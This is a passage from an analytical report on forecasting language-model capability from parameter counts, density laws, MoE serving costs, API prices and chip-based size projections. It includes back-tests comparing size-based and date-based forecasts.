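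They estimated effective size in two steps. First, they trained six small dense models, with between 5 million and 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the loss on benchmark answers. The formula was like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, but without the constant floor. Models this small mostly guess on the benchmarks, so the second step used larger models from ModelBest's MiniCPM-3 family to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. To find a model's effective size, they converted its score to a loss and the loss to a size, assuming that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

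Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Density rose from below 0.1 for Llama 1, released in February 2023, to about 3 for Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date and found that it doubled every 95 days, which they round to 3.3 months in their summary. The version of the law that Li tests has a doubling time of 3.5 months. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Tsinghua University.

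In a comparison outside the paper's sample, Artificial Analysis found that DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model of May 2025 matched a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained in a similar way in January. That is a fourfold reduction in size in about four months, somewhat faster than the law predicts. But the law describes the model with the most capability per parameter at each date, and a typical new model has less. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was among the best open models of its time but not among the most capable for its size.

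The choice of reference models affects the result, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. If another family of reference models needed four times as many parameters for the same gain in score, instead of twice as many, each doubling of density would count as two doublings and the doubling time would halve. The reference models were all trained on ModelBest's own data, and the largest one used to fit the loss formula has about 1/500 as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B (calculated).

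The fixed training length causes a further problem. Inverting the loss formula gives

effective size = (a / (L − b/D₀^β))^(1/α)

where L is the loss that matches the model's score and D₀ is 1 trillion tokens. As L approaches b/D₀^β, the lowest loss that a reference model of any size could reach on 1 trillion tokens, the effective size goes to infinity. Models trained on much more text can get close to that limit, and small differences in their scores then become large differences in density. The dense equivalent of 13 trillion parameters for V4-Pro came from a similar problem.

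Density also leaves out training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to more and better training text, and note that Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Training a Llama 3 model therefore took about 11 times as much compute as training a Llama 1 model of the same size.

This matters for estimates of algorithmic progress, which usually means the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Llama 3 came out 14 months after Llama 1. At one doubling every 3.3 months, density would have risen 19-fold in that time, so a model could match an older one with a nineteenth of the parameters. If it also trained on 11 times as many tokens, its training compute would fall only by a factor of about 1.8 (calculated). This estimate rests on only two token counts, but it shows that the densing law can't be used to measure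 algorithmic progress.

The definition of density is also ambiguous for MoE models, because actual size could mean total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's density would be 18 times higher using active rather than total parameters, equal to about 14 months of progress under the law (calculated). The law also does not apply to every ability, since Li found almost no improvement in factual recall at a fixed size.

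### Adding release date to the fit

If a model's score rises with both size and date, a fit that leaves out date gives

slope on size alone = b + c × d

Here b is the gain from a tenfold increase in size at a fixed date, c is the gain per month at a fixed size, and d is how many months later, on average, a model ten times larger came out. The second term is the part of the slope due to release date. It is zero if models of the same size don't improve over time, or if larger and smaller models came out at the same time on average.

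The twelve MoE models from the previous section are enough for a rough estimate. The table shows fits calculated from their total parameters, release months and October 2026 scores.

| Fit | Points per tenfold size | Points per month | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 10.0 | | 0.25 |
| Date only | | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Size and date | 7.9 | 1.25 | 0.59 |
| Size and date, without V4-Pro | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
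| Size only, the eight models from April to June 2026 | 9.5 | | 0.52 |

Including release date lowers the effect of a tenfold increase in size from 10.0 to 7.9 points, so about a fifth of the original slope was due to date. In this sample, a model ten times larger came out only 1.7 months later on average, which at 1.25 points per month accounts for the 2.1-point difference. Restricting the fit to a single quarter, another way to hold date constant, changes the slope even less.

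Release date matters more as a separate influence on the score. It accounts for more of the variation than size does, and in the combined fit a tenfold increase in size raises the score about as much as six months of progress. By the densing law, it would be equivalent to 11 months (both figures are calculated). The two figures agree only loosely, but they come from different models, tests and years.

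These estimates are very uncertain. With twelve models, the 95% interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in size runs from −2 to 18 points, and the interval for the effect of a release one month later runs from 0.2 to 2.3 points. Some of the apparent effect of date may also be due to the developer, because all six models from developers based in China are recent. Among the other six, the four older ones scored between 9.3 and 11.6, and the two newer ones, Command A+ and Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 13.1 and 22.9. Newer models therefore scored higher outside China too, though this comparison includes only six models.

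The low figure for d is partly due to chance, because the sample takes one model from each developer and happens to include both old large models and new small ones. A sample of only the leading open models would give a much higher d. Total size grew 4.2-fold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) to Kimi K3 (July 2026), which makes d about 30 months. With the same b and c, a fit on size alone would then give a slope of about 45 points, almost six times the effect of size itself (calculated).

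Adding date to the fit can't fully repair such a sample. When size and date move together, many combinations of the two effects fit the scores about equally well. The standard error of the size effect grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between date and the logarithm of size. In the sample of twelve, r² is 0.03, so the factor is almost exactly 1. At an r² of 0.9, it would be 3.2, and a forecaster would need about ten times as many models for the same precision.

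Comparing models from the same developer removes differences in skill and data, but the release dates also have to match closely. In the April releases, V4-Pro led the smaller V4-Flash by 4 points. After V4-Flash was updated in July, V4-Pro trailed by 6. DeepSeek then updated V4-Pro in August, and it scored 53 in the figures Willison cites. After adjusting for that month's index revision, which raised scores slightly, V4-Pro was ahead again by 1 or 2 points (calculated). The apparent effect of the same difference in size changed sign twice within four months.

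## What does price add, and can it replace specifications that are not published?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their flagship models, but they do publish prices per million tokens. A forecaster can't reliably work backwards from these prices to a parameter count, because price follows the cost of running a model only loosely. That cost depends on the model's architecture, but not on active parameters alone.

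### From architecture to serving cost

A provider groups conversations into batches, and each pass through the network writes one new token for every conversation in the batch. During the pass, the GPU reads the weights from memory and does the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time. For a dense model, the simplest formula in *Inference economics of language models* is

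GPU time per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

Here p is the number of bytes per weight, b is the number of conversations in the batch, B is the GPU's memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is its arithmetic speed in FLOP per second. A larger batch spreads the time spent reading the weights over more tokens, but each token still needs its own arithmetic.

In an MoE model, the arithmetic depends on the active parameters, while the reading depends on how many experts the whole batch uses. The expected number of weights read is

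weights read = W_shared + (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b) × W_experts

W_shared is the weights that every token uses, mainly attention, and W_experts is the weights in the experts. The ratio s is the number of experts divided by the number that run per token. If the router picks experts evenly and independently, one token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s, and all b tokens skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. By this formula, a batch of eight on DeepSeek-R1 uses 24% of the parameters (calculated). Jiang and colleagues measured 18%, so real requests probably share experts more often than they would by chance.

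The table compares the cost of a hypothetical MoE model with that of two dense models, one matching its active size and one its total size. The MoE model has 170 billion parameters at one byte each, 10 billion of them shared and 160 billion in experts. Each token uses one expert in 16, so the active size is 10 + 160/16 = 20 billion parameters. The costs are in dollars of GPU time per million tokens on Nvidia's H100 chip, using the hourly price ($2) and sustained speeds that Epoch assumes. They leave out stored context and traffic between GPUs.

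| Conversations per batch | Weights read by the MoE model | MoE, 20B of 170B active | Dense, 20B | Dense, 170B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20B | $4.49 | $4.49 | $38.16 |
| 8 | 75B | $2.09 | $0.56 | $4.77 |
| 32 | 150B | $1.05 | $0.14 | $1.19 |
| 128 | 170B | $0.30 | $0.04 | $0.30 |
| 4,096 | 170B | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.13 |

With one conversation, the MoE model costs as much as the small dense model. With 128 at once, it reads almost all its weights on every pass and costs as much as the large dense model. Its cost falls back to that of the small model only above about 2,400 conversations, where arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. In a dense model, arithmetic starts to take longer at about 280 conversations.

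Providers can't always use batches that large. Larger batches increase traffic between GPUs, which slows down every user's answer, and they need more memory for stored context. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, 4,096 conversations of 10,000 tokens each take 17 times as much memory as the weights in the example. Reading a conversation's stored context for every new token also costs about $0.16 per million tokens at any batch size, ten times as much as the arithmetic (all calculated).

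Models with less compact storage cost far more to run with long contexts. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. *Inference economics of language models* estimates that reading this stored data alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens when the context is 100,000 tokens long.

### The dense model that costs the same to run

Epoch AI worked out which dense model would match GPT-4 on each kind of cost. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so the comparison relies on an outside report that the model has 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts, two of which run per token.

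| Kind of cost | Size of the dense model with the same cost |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275B |
| Attention | 300B |
| Layers that must run one after another | 400B |
| Traffic between GPUs | 635B |
| Reading weights from memory | 1,800B |

Arithmetic takes most of the time when a model reads a prompt, because the GPU can process all the prompt's tokens in one slow pass. A provider that writes answers quickly has to use small batches, so reading weights and moving data matter more. For that case, Epoch used a geometric mean that gave memory half the weighting and layers and traffic a quarter each, and got a dense equivalent of about 950 billion parameters. The weighting is a judgement, but any similar choice gives a result well above the active size.

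Epoch's general rule for fast answers with short contexts is

dense equivalent for serving ≈ N × k^0.63 / E^0.44

where E is the number of experts and k the number that run. It gives about 90 billion parameters for Mixtral 8x22B and 360 billion for DeepSeek V4-Pro (the second is calculated). V4-Pro has far more experts than GPT-4, so its figure is a considerable extrapolation. It is also a different quantity from the dense equivalent for loss, which came out between 270 and 850 billion for the same model.

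The cost of input tokens should therefore follow active size, and the cost of quickly generated output tokens should depend more on total size. This matches Epoch's full cost model, which puts output tokens at $1.10 per million for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.27 for Llama 3 70B at similar speeds, although DeepSeek-V3 has only about half as many active parameters.

### One model at several prices

Cost varies a lot even for a single model. By the same cost model, Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens when the provider stores its weights in 16 bits and $0.23 in 4 bits, and the cheaper version is also faster. A newer chip or a different batch size changes the cost too.

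Providers then add a markup. Any company can host an open-weight model and undercut the others. *Inference economics of language models* estimated that leading hosts of Llama 3 charged less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. Closed models lack this direct competition because only the developer and its partners sell them. Thompson (2026), who keeps a large table of model sizes, notes that some laboratories price close to cost and others add a large profit.

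Mistral Large 4 launched at half price. Mistral AI's product page, *Mistral Large 4* (6 October 2026), shows the full prices of $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens crossed out beside the discounted ones. The table compares these prices with those of two earlier MoE models from the same company, taken from Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* (2026) and OpenRouter's *Mistral Large 3 2512*, a listing on a marketplace for model access.

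| Model | Total | Active | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 119B | 6.5B | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675B | 41B | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Mistral Large 4, discounted | 1,050B | 49B | $0.68 | $2.09 |
| Mistral Large 4, full price | 1,050B | 49B | $1.36 | $4.18 |

Suppose a forecaster knew only the sizes of the two earlier models and drew a line through them, plotting total size against price on logarithmic scales. For Mistral Large 4, the line gives 1.05 trillion parameters from the discounted input price and 1.3 trillion from the discounted output price, but 2.9 and 4.7 trillion from the full prices (all calculated). The first estimate is exactly right, but only by luck, because two models are too few to establish a line. The same line would put Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral AI sells for $1.50 (input) and $7.50 (output), at more than 3 trillion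 parameters, three times the size of the company's flagship.

A dataset may contain only one of these prices. On 7 October, ModelIndex.ai's *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), an automatic price tracker, listed the discounted price as the standard one. That was the more useful figure, since Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026) still reported the discounted $0.70 and $2.10 on 29 October. Mistral also charges 75% above list price for enterprise access to some models, so a large customer may pay a third price.

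Between those two dates, three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. The model's size stayed the same and its price barely changed.

### Better models cost more

Price can still predict capability, because developers charge more for models that customers find more useful. Understanding AI, a newsletter, compared Anthropic's three Claude 3 models of 2024. Haiku cost $0.25 per million input tokens and scored 75.2% on MMLU, Sonnet cost $3 and scored 79.0%, and Opus cost $15 and scored 86.8%. The order by price matched the order by score, although Anthropic had not published the models' sizes.

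The next release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 88.7%, higher than Opus, but cost a fifth as much, the same as the previous Sonnet. A forecast based on the older models' prices would have been about 79%. Price therefore needs a correction for release date, as size does.

Unlike a specification, price partly reflects the developer's own assessment of the model, because the developer sets it after testing the model and judging what customers will pay. Forecasters can legitimately use that assessment, but it doesn't show whether a larger total or active size makes a model better. Price is also not reliably useful for open models, where adding it worsened Nine Realm Labs' fits.

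### Sizing GPT-4o from its price and speed

In December 2024, before the current generation of large models, Erdil (2024) argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading closed models had shrunk since GPT-4. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also generated 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Using an internal Epoch cost model, Erdil estimated that a scaled-down GPT-4 would need to have about 200 billion parameters, an eighth of the original, to run at that speed and price, but warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

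Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was looser. The model generated about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A very efficient provider might just manage to serve the original GPT-4 at that speed and price, but without profit. Erdil assumed that Anthropic did make a profit, inferred that its model was smaller than GPT-4, and guessed 400 billion parameters.

Readers objected that cost depends on active rather than total parameters, and Epoch's GPT-4 comparison was the reply. When a provider generates answers quickly, it reads nearly all the weights on each pass, so speed is a better indicator of total size than of active size. Unlike price, speed includes no markup, but it still depends on the hardware and on how many users share each batch.

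Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the two sizes, so outsiders can't check the estimates directly. The first version of Li's factual test put GPT-4o at about 720 billion parameters and GPT-4 at 666 billion, which contradicts an eightfold reduction. But the audit showed that this version was unstable, and neither method settles the question.

Erdil also gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. At least one was, as xAI's chief executive said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion, according to Thompson. Open-weight models have grown too, from the 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3. The sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4 remain unknown, so the forecast is still unresolved.

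### Parameter counts from a price list

Erdil's method needs a cost model and a guess at the markup. A simpler approach is to fit a line to models whose prices and sizes are both public, then use it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their prices. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, tried this with LLM Stats, a dataset of about 276 models with sizes and prices where available, as of 20 April 2026. They found a correlation of 0.86 between input and output prices, but fitted only input prices because they expected output prices to be noisier for reasoning models.

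Price rose less than proportionally with size, and R² was 0.46 across all years. The researchers interpret the rise in the yearly correlation, from 0.38 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2026, as a sign that prices increasingly reflect size. However, the logarithmic fits they used for the estimates show a much weaker trend, with an R² of 0.53 in 2024, 0.45 in 2025 and 0.58 in 2026.

| Model | Input price | Estimated size | Range |
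|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1 million trillion |

Premoli and colleagues call their estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro likely inaccurate, because no other model in the data was as expensive. Their other estimates are hardly more believable. GPT-5.2 costs less than GPT-5.4 but is estimated to be more than six times as large, because its estimate uses the 2025 line and GPT-5.4's uses the 2026 line. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 is almost thirty times the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro, and even the bottom of its range is far above the 0.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters from Li's revised test.

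Much of the excess comes from fitting price as a function of size and then inverting the line. In the published estimates, doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by 4 on the 2026 line and by 8 on the 2025 line, so a model sold at twice the usual markup appears four or eight times too large. To predict size from price, size should have been fitted as a function of price. The slope of that line is the inverted slope multiplied by R², so for 2026 a doubled price would multiply the estimated size by about 2.2 instead of 4 (all calculated).

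Even a better fit would leave two problems. The models with known sizes are mostly ones that several companies can host, so a line fitted to their prices assumes thin markups and overestimates the size of closed models sold at higher markups. The study also fits a single parameter count for each model, although according to Epoch's analysis input prices should depend on active parameters, not total ones.

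### Forecasting capability from an inferred size

Suppose a forecaster nevertheless estimates a closed model's size from its price P and then forecasts its score from that size. The two fitted lines are

log N = u + v × log P

score = c + d × log N

and substituting the first into the second gives

score = (c + d × u) + d × v × log P

The forecast no longer depends on size. It is a linear function of price, so it can't contain more information than the price did. Its slopes come from two other samples instead of from the scores and prices themselves.

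With the 2026 line from Premoli and colleagues and the earlier fit of 10 points per tenfold increase in total size, doubling the price adds 6 points to the forecast. Claude Opus 4.7 gets 40 points and GPT-5.4 gets 34 only because Opus costs twice as much. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have the same price, so they get the same estimated size and score even if the newer model is better. The score can also look reasonable when the estimated size is absurd, because the range of 14 to 150 trillion parameters for Opus changes the score by only about 5 points either way (all calculated).

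The problem is worse when the inferred size comes from benchmark scores. Thompson estimates size from price, benchmark gains, evidence about computing clusters and statements from developers, and gives an estimate a higher grade when more of these signals agree. Thompson's published estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4 matched the later disclosure. This is evidence for the method, but the two models share a base, so they count as one test. Agreement between estimates is much weaker evidence if they share an input. Thompson cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters as an external check on an estimate for OpenAI's o1, but Erdil's figure was for GPT-4o, and both methods use price.

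Training compute estimates can be circular in the same way. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, some developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate, so it estimated the compute of their language models from benchmark scores. That is reasonable for counting large training runs, but fitting scores against compute with those models included partly recovers the relationship used to produce the estimates.

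Estimating model sizes from scores can greatly inflate the measured fit between size and score. Total size explained 25% of the variation in scores among the twelve MoE models fitted earlier. If we add twelve hypothetical closed models with the same scores, and use the fitted line to calculate their sizes from those scores, the slope stays at 10 points per tenfold increase in size but R² rises from 0.25 to 0.63 (calculated), with no new measurements. Thompson's table prints estimated sizes in italics, so a forecaster can remove them before fitting.

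## How reliable are forecasts made from specifications?

The estimates so far start from a published specification. No specification has been published for a 2028 model, so a forecaster has to predict one before working out what it implies. The most detailed attempt is a 2026 forecast of the largest models in each year up to 2031. It derives their sizes from chip memory and training compute, then infers their capability from those sizes.

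### From chips to model sizes

Memory speed limits how large a model can be and still answer quickly. Providers spread a very large model over several racks of chips, and each token passes through the racks in turn while the chips read the weights. The estimate is based on a target of 80 tokens per second for each user and an assumed three tokens per pass, because current systems guess a few tokens ahead and check them together. A pass can then take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

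Suppose that half of the memory holds weights and half holds the stored context of conversations. If a chip needs time T to read its whole memory, a pass through R racks has to satisfy

(R + 1) × T / 2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

because the pass reads all the weights in every rack and, added up over the racks, one rack's worth of context. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a T of 24 milliseconds, so R can be at most 2. Two racks have 28 terabytes of memory, and the half that holds weights has room for about 28 trillion parameters at half a byte each.

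Training compute sets a separate limit. The author estimates how much electrical power a leading developer can devote to one training run, converts it to chips, and assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' peak speed. That gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 and 2 × 10^28 for 2028.

The number of active parameters follows from the compute. If a model trains on r tokens per active parameter, its training compute is 6 × r × N_a², so

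N_a = √(C / (6 × r))

The forecast uses a ratio r of training tokens to active parameters. For a dense model r is 40, based on Meta's report on Llama 3. For an MoE model r is 3 times as high when the total size is 8 times the active size, and 6 times as high when it is 30 times. With 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute in 2026 and a total size 8 times the active size, the forecast is √(1.3 × 10^27 / (6 × 120)), or 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total.

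In the forecast, training text runs short from 2027. A 2028 model with a total-to-active parameter ratio of 30 should have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens, but the author assumes only 200 trillion unique tokens exist. The author splits this 4.5-fold shortfall evenly between repeating the text 2.1 times and making the model 2.1 times larger than it would otherwise be, which gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion in total.

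| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest total size that memory allows | Total / active | Active | Passes over the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 20T to 27T | 8 | 1.3T | 1 | 10T |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 83T | 8 | 3.8T | 1.3 | 30T |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 442T | 30 | 7.9T | 2.1 | 240T |
| 2029 | 8 × 10^28 | 1,700T | 30 | 22T | 2.9 | 650T |
| 2030 | 1 × 10^29 | 2,900T | 30 | 26T | 3.1 | 790T |
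| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | not estimated | 30 | 48T | 3.9 | 1,400T |

In 2026 and 2027, memory limits the size indirectly by keeping the ratio at 8. A ratio of 30 would require 96 trillion parameters in 2027, more than the 83 trillion that memory allows. From 2028, memory allows a ratio of 30, and developers' training compute limits the size instead.

### From sizes to capability

The 2028 model is 24 times as large as the 2026 one, but the author bases the estimated improvement on training compute, which grows 15-fold, and adjusts it for sparsity using Abnar and colleagues' January 2025 study. From that study's charts, the author concludes that an MoE model with a ratio of 8 performs as well as a dense model trained with 3 times the compute, and one with a ratio of 30 as well as a dense model trained with 6 times. Moving from 8 to 30 therefore doubles the effective compute, which brings the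 total gain to 30×. The author lowers this to perhaps 20× because the 2028 model has to repeat its training text.

The forecast estimates the effect of a 20× increase in compute from the gap between two known models. The 2026 model is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. One-twentieth of its compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the forecast matches to the base model of GPT-4o. That base model probably used three times as much compute, but the forecast assumes that it was too small to use all of it well. The forecast also relies on guesses that OpenAI later built GPT-5.1 on the same base and that GPT-5.1 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2028 model should therefore be better than Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 is better than Sonnet 4.5. The step from 2028 to 2031 should be about 1.5 times smaller, because compute grows only 11-fold, sparsity adds nothing further and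 the shortage of text gets worse.

Neither developer has published the size or training compute of any of these models, so each link in this comparison is a guess, and the author words it as one. Stating the result as a gap between known models still has the advantage that, unlike an index score, it doesn't depend on which version of an index people use in 2028.

### How much the assumptions matter

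The table shows what happens to the 2028 total when one assumption changes and the rest of the method stays the same (all calculated).

| Change | Total size in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 240T |
| Twice as many training tokens per active parameter | 200T |
| Twice as much unique text | 170T |
| Half the training compute | 140T |
| Total / active ratio of 8 instead of 30 | 75T |

The ratio of total to active parameters matters most, and it is the developer's choice rather than a physical limit. With a ratio of 8, the 2028 model has slightly more active parameters (9.4 trillion) but less than a third as many in total. The forecast of 240 trillion total parameters therefore depends mostly on how sparse developers choose to make their models.

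Readers objected to several steps of the forecast. One argued that the tokens-per-parameter rule comes from experiments with too little compute, and that under Farseer, a newer scaling law, the best ratio rises with the compute budget. The author replied that Farseer's own experiments stop at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and admitted to holding the ratio constant "merely on priors". The reader then plotted the older type of formula's errors on Farseer's data. The formula explained 99% of the variation, but its errors followed a pattern, which suggests that they would grow at larger budgets. This dispute matters little for the total size, as the second row of the table shows.

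A more serious weakness is that outsiders don't know how much text a leading developer has. A reader pointed out that images, video and code from users could add a lot, though a token of code may lower the loss less than a token of ordinary prose.

Another reader doubted the benefit of increasing sparsity, since with unlimited data any system can turn into a giant lookup table. The author agreed that high sparsity helps less when text is scarce. The forecast uses a ratio of 30 in 2028, just when the shortage becomes severe, which weakens the case for that ratio. By 2031 the model repeats its training text almost four times, and Jha and colleagues found that small MoE models got noticeably worse at four repetitions.

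The hardware may also arrive late. The 2028 model depends on Kyber, a larger rack that Nvidia plans, and one reader cited a SemiAnalysis report of a further delay. For the racks before Kyber, the author puts the limit at 83 trillion parameters.

There is little to check the forecast against so far. The 3 and 6 trillion parameters that xAI has disclosed for Grok-4 and Grok-5 are about half the method's forecasts for 2025 and 2026. That is reasonably close for such an indirect method, although xAI is only one developer and the forecast describes the largest model that any developer could sensibly build.

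### Testing forecasts on the past

A forecast for 2028 can't be checked yet, but a forecasting method can be tested by using older data to predict results that are already known. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested six methods this way.

The test used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, sorted by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. Each method was fitted to the oldest group and used to predict the next, then fitted to the two oldest groups and used to predict the third, and so on. This way, no method was fitted to models newer than the ones it had to predict.

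All six methods start from training compute or release date. Two predict a benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it to a score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises the model's results on the other benchmarks. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten.

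| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 did best. The researchers warn that few models are on the frontier, so the errors are noisy, and that some test periods were only two months long.

They also tested how well each quantity predicts scores for all the models, not only those at the frontier, and the order reversed. Release date had the largest error, 14.6 points, against 10.2 for training compute, 8.0 for the Arena rating and 6.8 for PC-1. The two results are consistent because release date helps predict how good the best models will be, but not whether a particular model will be one of them. Developers at the frontier improve their methods and increase their compute at a fairly steady rate.

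Pimpale and colleagues did not test parameter counts because they wanted a method that works for closed frontier models. Developers of these models often keep parameter counts, training compute and dataset sizes secret, but release dates and Arena ratings are public. The final forecasts leave out compute for the same reason, and they use the Arena rating instead of PC-1 because not every frontier model has the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly makes simple forecasts by extending its common capability scale over time.

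Forecasts from dates alone can still be very wide. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They fitted almost everything to models that predated the spread of long reasoning, and expected this might make their predictions too low.

### A held-out test on models released since July 2026

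The back-test leaves open whether parameter counts would beat release dates, and the twelve earlier MoE models can help to answer that. The lines fitted to them give scores on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, while the newest models have scores on version 5.0, so the predictions need converting first. Four MoE models from before July have scores on both versions. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, in a copy from 30 October 2026, gives Mistral Small 4 a score of 4, Command A+ 6, Nemotron 3 Ultra 12 and MiniMax M3 19. Their scores on the older version were 11.3, 13.1, 22.9 and 29.2. The line through these pairs is

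new score = 0.79 × old score − 4.9

and it misses none of the four by more than 1.3 points. It also puts DeepSeek V4-Pro at 23.6, and the leaderboard gives the August version 23.

The test covers eight open-weight models from the same leaderboard whose size and release month are known. It leaves out V4-Pro because the earlier fit already contains it. Most of the release dates come from *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, and Qwen3.8 27B was out by August. The last three columns give values calculated from the earlier fits and converted to the new version.

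| Model | Released | Total | Actual score | From total size | From date | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | 2,800B | 46 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | 1,050B | 26 | 14 | 20 | 21 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | October | 560B | 29 | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 552B | 32 | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| Beam 1.0 | October | 501B | 18 | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| MiniMax M3.1-Flash | October | 428B | 29 | 11 | 20 | 19 |
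| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October | 120B | 14 | 7 | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (dense) | August | 27B | 20 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| Typical error | | | | 17.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 |

Forecasts from size alone were poor. They were too low for all eight models, and their typical error was only a point smaller than the 18.4 from guessing the earlier models' average every time. Active parameters did about as well as total parameters, with an error of 16.9. Release date alone was clearly better, and adding size to it improved the result by less than a point.

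A second version of the test needs no conversion, because it fits new lines to the four earlier models' version 5.0 scores. The typical error is then 15.5 points for forecasts from size and 9.1 for forecasts from date (calculated). Four models are far too few for a reliable line, and the size line gives Qwen3.8 27B a score of −8. But forecasts from date are more accurate than forecasts from size in both versions.

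Even the date line was too low for six of the eight models. Developers improved faster in the second half of 2026 than one would expect from the earlier models. The clearest example is MiniMax's M3.1-Flash, which has the same total and active size as M3, came out four months later and scores 10 points higher.

Size did better at ranking the new models than at predicting their scores. Total size accounts for 53% of the variation in scores among the eight, but only 31% if Kimi K3.1 Pro is excluded (calculated). Date alone predicts a score of 20 for all seven October models, whose actual scores run from 14 to 46. As in the back-test, date helps predict the general level of scores, but other information is needed to tell apart models from the same period.

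Every method's largest error is on K3.1 Pro. It is also the only test model larger than any in the earlier fit, so the fitted line had to extrapolate. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* lists it with 104 billion active parameters, about twice the outside estimate for its predecessor, K3. Large models can also score lower than their size suggests. On Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scores 318 with 2.4 trillion parameters, while its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 with 180 billion. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b scores 240 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, and K3.1 Pro scores 341.

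### Laws fitted to small models

The held-out test extrapolated from 1.6 to 2.8 trillion parameters. The forecast above extrapolates scaling laws much further. Abnar and colleagues' largest runs used 10^21 FLOP, and the one larger test of the Ling team's formula used about 5 × 10^21. The 2026 model in the forecast uses more than a million times as much compute as Abnar and colleagues' largest runs, and the 2031 model more than 200 million times as much.

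Extrapolating that far can make the sparsity multiplier very wrong. The fitted formula of Abnar and colleagues can be solved for the compute that a dense model would need to match an MoE model. For dense budgets of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP, this gives a multiplier of about 4× at a ratio of 8 and 7 to 8.5× at a ratio of 30, close to the forecast's 3× and 6×. At 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the same formula gives a multiplier of more than a million at a ratio of 8 (all calculated). The sparsity term causes this, as it did for V4-Pro's implausible dense equivalent of 13 trillion parameters.

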